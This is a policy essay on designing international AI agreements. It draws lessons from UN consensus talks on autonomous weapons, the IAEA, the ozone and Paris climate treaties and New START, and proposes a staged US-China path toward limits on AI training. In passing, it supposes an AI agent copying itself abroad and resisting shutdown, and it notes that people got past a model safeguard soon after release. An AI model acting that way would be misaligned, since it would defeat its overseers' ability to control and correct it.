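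The UN General Assembly set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the scientific panel. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership, the panel presents its annual reports at the Dialogue, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. This gives scientists a regular audience of governments, but the Dialogue can't negotiate an agreement.

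### How one state can block a text

Under a consensus rule, any government can veto a text, but only by formally objecting. If none objects, the chair adopts the text, even if some governments dislike it. In the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, the majority made substantial concessions to avoid an objection.

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Around 100 countries backed an effort to regulate the weapons by 2028, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, as Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*,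 describes how the wording changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed words. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate".
3. On Friday the text called for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
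4. During the night this became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions. By 3:30 it said "elaborate", and the prohibitions had gone.

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral. But AP also reports that governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord.

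The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The other delegates couldn't tell whether this was a real constraint or a tactic, a difficulty Putnam described in two-level games. Each of the majority's concessions probably seemed better than going home with nothing. But the majority got little in return, because Russia and the United States can still block any text that emerges by 2028.

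Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", AP reports. All the main military powers are still in the talks, and a treaty written elsewhere might not include them all. Consensus has also worked in this forum before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies depended on them. The consensus rule works badly when a powerful state already wants what the others hope to ban, and limits on AI training face that problem today.

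A determined chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the Mexican foreign minister declared the texts adopted despite Bolivia's protests, arguing that consensus didn't give one country a veto. She probably couldn't have overruled the United States in the same way.

### What a vote can and cannot do

When a treaty text stalls in consensus talks, governments can sometimes get it adopted by moving it to a body that votes. Two treaties adopted this way had very different outcomes.

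In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't enter into force unless India ratifies it, so the vote didn't remove India's veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The General Assembly adopted it within a week, and it entered into force the following year because ratification by any 50 countries was enough.

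Voting therefore helps most with measures that can work without the objectors, such as inspections of large data centres on the supporters' own territory.

UN decisions on AI itself have become more divided since 2024.

| Date | Decision | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Promote safe and trustworthy AI | No vote needed | Proposed it |
| July 2024 | Help poorer countries gain access to AI, a Chinese proposal | Consensus | Supported it |
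| August 2025 | Create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus | Did not block it |
| February 2026 | Appoint the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Voted against |
| November 2026 | Support the panel and the Dialogue, a Russian proposal (in committee) | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions | Voted against |

The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The UN also adopted a Chinese resolution, with US support (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). In August 2025 the European Union was still pleased with the consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

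By November 2026 the European Union was on the losing side of a vote about the same two bodies. The 79 countries that voted yes, including China, India and Brazil according to the Russian news agency TASS, made up 58% of those who voted yes or no but only 41% of the UN's members. EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42.

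Hardly any of the objections that EconoTimes reports concerned the danger from AI. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. Zambia's objection would be the cheapest to remove, since delegates and advisers cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

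Russia won the vote in committee, but a Dialogue that all members had accepted now looks more like one side's project. The full General Assembly is due to consider the text in December. Its resolutions on such subjects aren't binding, and the text covers only non-military uses of AI.

Another limit of majorities is that they can leave out major military powers, as votes on military AI show. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that a committee approved a text on the subject in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later, a similar resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States now among the opponents. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* also records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand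 human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Six of the nine countries against have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them.

The votes on the UN text suggest that a government may reject a demand from a UN majority even when it has already promised something similar on its own terms. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed much the same in 2024. However, the UN text also covered communications systems and referred to eliminating nuclear weapons, and the United States had a new president by the time of the votes.

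### One treaty or a framework with protocols

Negotiators can put everything into one treaty, or start with a framework convention that sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The ozone agreements followed the second pattern. A 1985 convention committed states to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. States can join a convention without joining its protocols. On climate, the United States joined the 1992 framework convention but never joined the Kyoto Protocol.

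A framework convention would suit AI in some ways. Governments could agree now on definitions, a small staff and regular meetings, then add a protocol on incident reports and later one on training. The risk is that they never adopt the protocols.

Procedural rules pose a less obvious risk. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they have decided nearly everything by consensus since their first meeting in 1995. The weapons convention that failed to open negotiations in November is also a framework with protocols, and every new protocol requires consensus. Founders of an AI framework should therefore settle how members will adopt protocols before anyone knows which ones they will want to block. They could require a two-thirds majority that includes the United States and China. This would recognise the veto those two have in practice without giving one to every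 other member.

A single treaty has a different advantage, because countries can accept one part in exchange for another. China might accept inspections only if the same treaty gave it access to chips. With separate protocols, it could join the one on chips but not the one on inspections. But a single treaty also gives opponents more reasons to vote no, and one unpopular clause can block the rest.

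The legal form can change who is able to block an agreement. The 2015 Paris climate agreement legally requires countries to submit a national target but not to meet it, which allowed President Obama to join without asking the Senate. On the last day of negotiations, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, where they had expected "should". "Shall" might have meant that the agreement needed the votes of 67 senators. The French hosts corrected it as a typing error. Avoiding the Senate also made it easier for the next president to leave the agreement.

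An AI agreement could similarly combine a binding duty to report incidents with non-binding guidance on how to test models. A non-binding promise would be a poor fit for a training limit, because each government would be giving up something it considers vital and would want the strongest commitment the other can make.

### When the treaty starts to bind

Drafters also have to decide how many ratifications bring a treaty into force, and whose. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, the other industrialised countries could reach only 47% without Russia, so the rule gave Russia a veto even though it named no country. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union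 had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

An AI treaty could count computing power instead of emissions. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States has 70% of the world's advanced AI chips, China has 15%, and many other countries share the rest.

| Who has to ratify | Can the US block it? | Can China block it? | Can the others together block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
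| Any 20 countries | No | No | Yes |
| Countries with 60% of the chips | Yes | No | No |
| Countries with 90% of the chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and China, by name | Yes | Yes | No |

With a 60% threshold, the treaty could take effect without China, and the Senate would almost certainly refuse to ratify it for that reason. A 90% threshold would require both the United States and China to join, but it would also require some other countries, and a few small ones with large data centres could demand large concessions. For a limit on training, it seems simplest to name the United States and China as countries that must join. An American senator could then vote for the treaty knowing that it would bind the United States only if it also bound China.

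Parts of the agreement could take effect before the United States and China join. Reporting duties could begin after five ratifications, and the training limit only after both countries had joined. The first members would then have working procedures by the time either country was ready to join.

### Penalties, money and what the studies show

Besides restricting trade with outsiders, members of the ozone treaty encouraged poorer countries to join by creating a fund in 1990 to cover their extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had made clear that they wanted this kind of help. An AI fund could similarly reward poorer countries that agreed not to host forbidden training, but it would do nothing to persuade the United States, which would probably have to pay for much of it.

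*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to find out which treaties work. It reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 best. It found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed able to improve the results in these other fields.

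This weakens the hope that a well-worded promise will slow down AI development, but it is hard to estimate what would have happened without a treaty. Suppose a treaty leads 20 countries to cut their risky training runs from ten a year to four, though only 12 of them have ratified it. The other eight make the same cut because their companies adopt the same safety methods. A comparison of members with non-members would show no effect, even though the treaty led all 20 countries to cut their risky runs by 60%. Such a comparison can also overestimate a treaty's effect if countries ratify it because they were already going to change their behaviour.

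The finding about enforcement calls for similar caution. Downs and colleagues argued that governments choose what they sign, and may accept strong penalties only where they already expect to gain from cooperating. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty might drive states away without improving the behavior of those that remain. An average over hundreds of treaties is also weak evidence about one that depends mainly on two rivals. The review is better evidence against relying on promises alone than for any particular penalty.

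The reason trade treaties do well may also matter. Countries harmed by a violation have a motive to respond, and they can do so by limiting the violator's sales in their markets. An AI agreement that made access to chips depend on compliance would have some of the same strength, as long as the countries supplying the chips were willing to cut off violators.

### How the atomic agency gained its powers

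Supporters of an international AI agency, including Norway's prime minister, often compare it to the IAEA. The IAEA took more than 40 years to acquire its present powers.

In December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan had stalled, President Eisenhower made a much less ambitious proposal to the UN General Assembly. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he suggested that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. No country would have to disarm first. The Soviet Union was initially suspicious but later joined the negotiations, and 81 countries approved the agency's statute in October 1956.

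The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from five nuclear countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada), so no single country could block it. The agency started work in 1957. It never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described, because the United States and others preferred to supply their customers directly.

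Inspections also began modestly. India and other countries objected that inspectors would watch poorer states while the nuclear powers did as they liked. The agency agreed on its first inspection rules in 1961. They covered only small reactors that a government or its supplier had placed under the agency's supervision, so a country with one inspected reactor could have another that was never inspected.

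The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, closed much of this gap. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors mostly checked the material governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly.

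Governments responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. Each state decides whether to accept it. More than 140 have, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### What an AI agency would lack

Countries accepted IAEA inspectors partly to get reactors and fuel, and suppliers could insist on inspections as a condition of sale. Access to advanced chips could be a similar incentive for countries that buy them, though less so for China.

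Nuclear inspectors also measure a physical material, so they can look for any that goes missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors could count AI chips in the same way, but that wouldn't show which models a company has already trained, and someone can copy a model's weights while leaving the original in place.

A bigger difference is who has to accept the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted states other than the superpowers, so the superpowers had good reason to strengthen its inspections. An AI agency that copied this bargain and exempted American and Chinese companies would miss most of the danger.

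The atomic agency also had time to learn from its failures. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme for years, but Iraq hadn't finished a bomb when they found it, and governments then had six years to improve the rules. An AI agency that missed a secret training run might not get a second chance. Within its first few years, it would need inspection powers comparable to those agreed in 1997, but governments today resist much weaker ones.

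## Strengthening an agreement over time and keeping states in it

A first AI agreement will probably be weaker than its supporters want, so it matters a great deal whether governments can strengthen it later and whether they stay in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency took four decades to gain its present powers. Governments strengthened the ozone treaties much faster, and according to Finke, no country has withdrawn from them.

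### How governments tightened the ozone treaties

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to organise talks on a protocol that they hoped to finish in 1987. They finished the Montreal Protocol that year and later tightened its limits several times. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, an official American history, describes the early changes.

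| Meeting | Duties of rich countries | Duties of poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | Cooperate on research | The same |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998 | The same cuts, up to ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 | End it by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFC use by 1996 | No change to the date for CFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 85% by 2036 | Cut them by 80 to 85% by the mid-2040s |

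In five years, a promise to halve CFC use by 1998 had become a promise to end it by 1996.

Governments could move this quickly partly because the protocol has two procedures for changing it. To control a new chemical, they adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, they adopt an adjustment, which binds every member without another ratification. Under the original text, which UNEP publishes, members had to seek consensus on an adjustment first. If that failed, a two-thirds majority could adopt it, provided those countries accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Since 1992, the two-thirds majority has instead had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.

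An adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it, according to the notes to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The London meeting produced both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments, agreed on 29 June 1990, were in force by 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added other chemicals, needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992.

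A government that dislikes an adjustment can escape it only by leaving the protocol. In practice, members have agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a government has less reason to hold out if it knows the others could outvote it.

Members also have to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The London adjustments followed the first of these reviews. One panel covers technology and costs, and includes engineers from industries that used the chemicals. Atmospheric scientists could show that CFCs were dangerous, but ministers also needed to know whether factories could clean circuit boards without them.

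Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol. They later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992, and these restrictions seem to have been one reason. A country could avoid the restrictions without joining by showing that it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

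Rich members also helped poorer ones pay for the switch through the Multilateral Fund. The fund began interim operations on 1 January 1991, according to its *The challenge*, and later became permanent. It might pay for new equipment in a refrigerator factory, for example, but not for the whole factory.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have treated most violations as problems to solve. In the mid-1990s Russia said it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members restricted its CFC exports but also helped pay to close its plants, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

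By 2016 the ozone treaties worked well enough for members to use them against climate change, by limiting HFCs through the Kigali amendment. The amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and at least 138 parties have ratified it, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. Poorer countries again receive help through the Multilateral Fund. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

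The procedures only partly explain why governments were able to strengthen the agreement on CFCs. By the time governments agreed to end CFC use, DuPont and its competitors were preparing to sell substitutes, so a complete ban cost them less than it would have a few years earlier. Nobody has a comparable substitute for a more capable AI model.

### Why the Paris Agreement has tightened slowly

The Paris climate agreement relies on countries to raise their own targets. Every five years, each country submits a new pledge that is supposed to go further than its last. Between pledges, governments review their collective progress.

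Every year UNEP estimates how much the world would warm by 2100. The 2015 and 2025 figures below come from IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| If countries... | Estimate in 2015 | Estimate in 2025 | Estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue their current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
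| carry out their pledges | 3 to 3.5°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C | 2.6°C |

A drop of about one degree would prevent a great deal of harm. However, UNEP changed its methods during the decade, so its estimates are hard to compare, and it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to the Paris Agreement. The cost of clean energy has fallen sharply since 2015, partly because of government policies, but governments might have adopted many of those policies without the agreement.

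Progress is still far too slow to meet the agreement's goal. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. The world would need to cut them by 45% even to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after exceeding it.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but no country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States left in November 2020, and President Biden brought it back three months later. The three-year wait no longer applied when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He gave notice that month, and the United States was out a year later.

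The second withdrawal is one reason the estimate for pledges got worse this year. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that researchers also revised past emissions upwards. According to Mail & Guardian, the gap between what countries pledge and what they do has narrowed, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the withdrawal.

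The five-yearly pledges are often called a "ratchet", because each is meant to lock in progress and add to it. One reason progress is slow is that if every pledge has to beat the last one, a country has reason to start low to leave room for improvement. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that analysts consider China's target for 2035 easy to reach, and that Russia and Turkey seem to have pledged less than their existing policies would achieve.

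Many countries are also late in setting new targets. By September 2025, only 60 had submitted or announced targets for 2035, and no G20 member had strengthened its target for 2030, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). When a large country leaves, the others have to do more to reach the same goal. UNEP calculated that the rest of the world would have to cut another 2 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year to make up for growing American emissions, according to PBS's *Climate-fighting efforts have barely moved the needle, UN report finds*.

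An ozone adjustment avoids some of this because governments agree on a common schedule at one meeting, so each accepts a stricter limit knowing that its competitors must meet one too. Under the Paris Agreement, a government that raises its target has no guarantee that others will follow.

The negotiators in Paris may still have been right to choose voluntary pledges, because binding targets would probably have kept the United States out from the start, as they had with Kyoto, and perhaps China and India too. But an AI agreement based on voluntary pledges would probably have the same weakness as the Paris Agreement, since each government could pledge to limit training runs to a size that its companies were not planning to exceed.

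### How New START came to an end

An agreement can also grow weaker while its text stays the same. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Its ten-year term could be extended by up to five years, and the two governments extended it for the full five in early 2021, days before it would have expired.

By then there had been no inspections under the treaty since March 2020, when both sides stopped them because of the pandemic. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. For the treaty's last three years, each side mostly had to rely on its own intelligence to know whether the other was complying.

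In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in over 30 years, no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Trump then called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Within days, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

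Such informal restraint can last for a while. In the 1980s both superpowers mostly respected an arms treaty that the US Senate had never approved. But a president can quickly abandon such restraint, and without inspections each side may suspect that the other already has.

New START also became less attractive to Washington because it covered only two countries. China was building up its arsenal quickly and refused to join talks on limiting it. The landmine treaty lost five members after a country outside it became a threat. A limit on AI training between the United States and China could come under similar pressure if a third country started catching up.

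### Choices about duration, review and exit

Negotiators have found several ways to decide how long a treaty lasts and how a state can leave.

| Arrangement | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No end date, but a state can leave after giving notice | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | A new government can leave within months |
| A fixed term, after which members decide whether to continue | Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members made permanent after 25 years | Members may fail to agree and let it lapse |
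| A fixed term with one limited extension | New START | The limits end on a known date even if both sides still want them |
| A minimum term, after which one state's notice ends the treaty for everyone | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | One state can release all the others |
| No exit during the first few years | Montreal Protocol and Paris Agreement | A hesitant government may not join |

An easy exit makes a treaty less secure, but it can also make a cautious government more willing to join. Many arms treaties try to balance these effects by letting a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state itself decides whether they have, so the clause mostly requires it to give a reason.

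A notice period gives the other members time to persuade a departing state to stay, or to prepare for its exit. In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice because it had already given the rest in 1993. Many governments have never accepted that the withdrawal was legal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

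Members can use regular reviews to tighten a treaty or correct a mistake without putting the whole treaty up for renewal. A treaty with regular reviews and no end date seems the safest choice if members already trust each other, but states that don't trust each other may insist on an end date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a compromise of this kind because, in 1968, some countries did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever.

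### A five-year limit with conditions for relaxing it

Finke considers how an agreement limiting the computing power used for AI training should end. He looked at eight earlier treaties and found that none sets conditions for declaring success and lifting the limits. Ozone treaties don't need such conditions, because nobody expects to want CFCs again. But most people who favour limits on AI want companies to develop more capable models once they can do so safely.

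He proposes the following arrangement:

1. The limits take effect immediately and last for five years.
2. During that time, members set up an organisation that proposes conditions for raising the limits. The conditions must address uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. If members have not agreed on the conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two more years or let it end.
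4. A member can withdraw because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice.

Finke borrows from the Vienna Convention the idea of leaving difficult details until later. In 1985 governments postponed the limits until they knew more, but because AI develops so fast, Finke would impose the limits first and decide later when to relax them.

Members could require an absence of accidents before easing the limits. This would be easy to observe but would not show that more capable models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Members could instead require a model that resists every attempt to make it help with something dangerous. But Finke describes a safeguard that no single tester got past in all ten test cases during about 3,000 hours of testing. After its developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days.

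He bases the notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the agreement required four months' notice, a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to exceed the limit just as the outsider finished building. If it required a year's notice, the member would have to wait eight months longer.

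Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010, so more than half of those agreements require a longer wait. He would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The reasoning works for a newcomer, but the United States and China may worry more about each other. A member could spend the five years running existing models in enormous data centres, which the agreement would allow. With the data centres already built, it could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. The other members would have had four months to prepare, and would probably have spent them planning their own training runs.

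Negotiators could reduce this danger by keeping inspectors in place throughout the notice period and for some time afterwards. They could also let members raise the limit together if an outsider starts to catch up, so that none has to leave to respond.

A larger problem is that the limits lapse after five years if the members can't agree, so a government that wants them gone only has to keep disagreeing. New START ended in much the same way. Companies would also know the date and could prepare for it. If the limits instead stayed until members agreed to relax them, any member could block that forever, which might deter a government that is unsure about joining. A compromise would be to keep the limits in force after five years but make it easier for members to leave from then on. A government that wanted out would at least have to announce that it was leaving and take the blame.

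### A possible sequence for AI

An AI training limit would need something like the ozone adjustments just to stay as strict as it was at the start, because training methods keep improving. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model by two thirds each year, after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computing. Scher and colleagues would let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and want few countries involved in those decisions so that changes can be quick.

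American senators might object to approving a limit that officials could later tighten without their consent. The treaty could address this by setting a range in advance. For example, the Senate might approve a limit of 10^25 FLOP and allow member states to lower it as far as 10^24, while any lower limit would need a new Senate vote.

The sequence below illustrates how the United States and China could move from reporting accidents to limiting training. Other countries could join at any stage.

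| Step | What the governments do | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident reports | Tell each other about serious AI incidents within a day | Each has reported an accident at one of its own companies, or a year has passed |
| 2. Shared tests | Have teams from both countries test the same released models | The two teams reach the same conclusions about ten models |
| 3. Chip register | Declare large data centres and let inspectors count the chips at some of them | The counts match the declarations for six months |
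| 4. First limit | Forbid training runs larger than the largest so far | A model reaches a level of danger that both governments defined beforehand |
| 5. Stricter limit | Lower the limit and keep it there | Members agree that the conditions for relaxing it are met |

The first trigger includes a time limit because a government could otherwise delay the second step by never admitting to an accident. The next two show whether the governments can check each other's claims. The fourth depends on how dangerous the models are, and they could become dangerous enough to meet it while officials are still arguing about step 2. The agreement would therefore need an emergency rule. For example, if an agent copied itself to computers abroad and resisted attempts to shut it down, both governments could order a 60-day pause in the largest training runs while experts investigated.

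No trigger can force the United States or China to take the next step. Members of the ozone protocol can outvote one country, but an agreement between two rivals lasts only while both want it. Triggers can still help, because a government that refused to take the next step would have to explain why it was ignoring a test it had helped write.

### Whether there is enough time

The ozone treaties were slow by the standards of AI, though they are often called a quick success. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. At the rate of progress that the UN's scientific panel cites, AI would become able to complete software tasks 20 to 180 times as long in that much time. Even the London adjustments took eight months to come into force, enough time for the length of those tasks to grow to two to four times what it was.

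This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. AI systems that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and a training limit should slow the improvement. AI companies could also comply much faster than chemical companies did, because they can stop a training run the same day, while manufacturers needed years to redesign refrigerators and convert factories.

But negotiators cannot work much faster than they did in the 1980s, and engineers still have to build the devices that would verify a limit. Chesterman describes the general dilemma that a technology is easier to regulate early, when little is known about its risks, than later, when the risks are clear. The ozone problem developed slowly, so negotiators had time to learn about it. With AI, if governments take the five steps above one at a time, with a year or more for each, they might reach the training limit only after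 companies have built the models it was meant to prevent.

Governments could save time by working on several steps at once. Engineers can develop chip seals while diplomats discuss incident reports, and lawyers can draft the training limit before anyone is ready to sign it. They could also follow Finke and agree on a temporary limit first. This would give them time for everything else, but it would be much harder to negotiate, because leaders would have to accept the most demanding part while they trusted each other least. If dangerous models are only two or three years away, a gradual process is unlikely to be fast enough, and a temporary limit would be worth a large political effort. If they are 15 years away, the gradual process has a much better chance of success.

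### Whether weak first steps lead to stronger ones

The ozone treaties are the best evidence that an agreement can be strengthened over time. In Vienna, governments that disagreed about limits still agreed to share research and keep talking. By the time they met in London, they had expert panels, officials who knew each other, and companies that expected to profit from a ban. Each step made the next one easier. A channel for reporting AI incidents might help in the same way, by giving American and Chinese officials their first experience of trusting each other with bad news about their own companies.

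A weak step could also replace a stronger one, as seems to have happened after the partial test ban of 1963. Leaders may consider the matter closed, and companies that dislike a training limit could point to the incident channel as proof that the limit is unnecessary.

Experiments on climate policy suggest that this worry is reasonable. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a painless measure, such as enrolling households in green electricity plans by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the painless measure would achieve, and support for that measure did not fall. Political leaders may respond differently from survey participants, but the result suggests that supporters of a training limit should welcome the incident channel and say plainly that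 it does nothing to stop companies from building dangerous models.

The governments that adopted the Vienna Convention also set a target date for negotiating limits, which many weak agreements lack. Washington and Beijing have announced no such date for their incident channel. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December, they could give their officials a deadline for proposing a plan to test models together. A government could agree to that deadline even if it was not ready to accept any limits.
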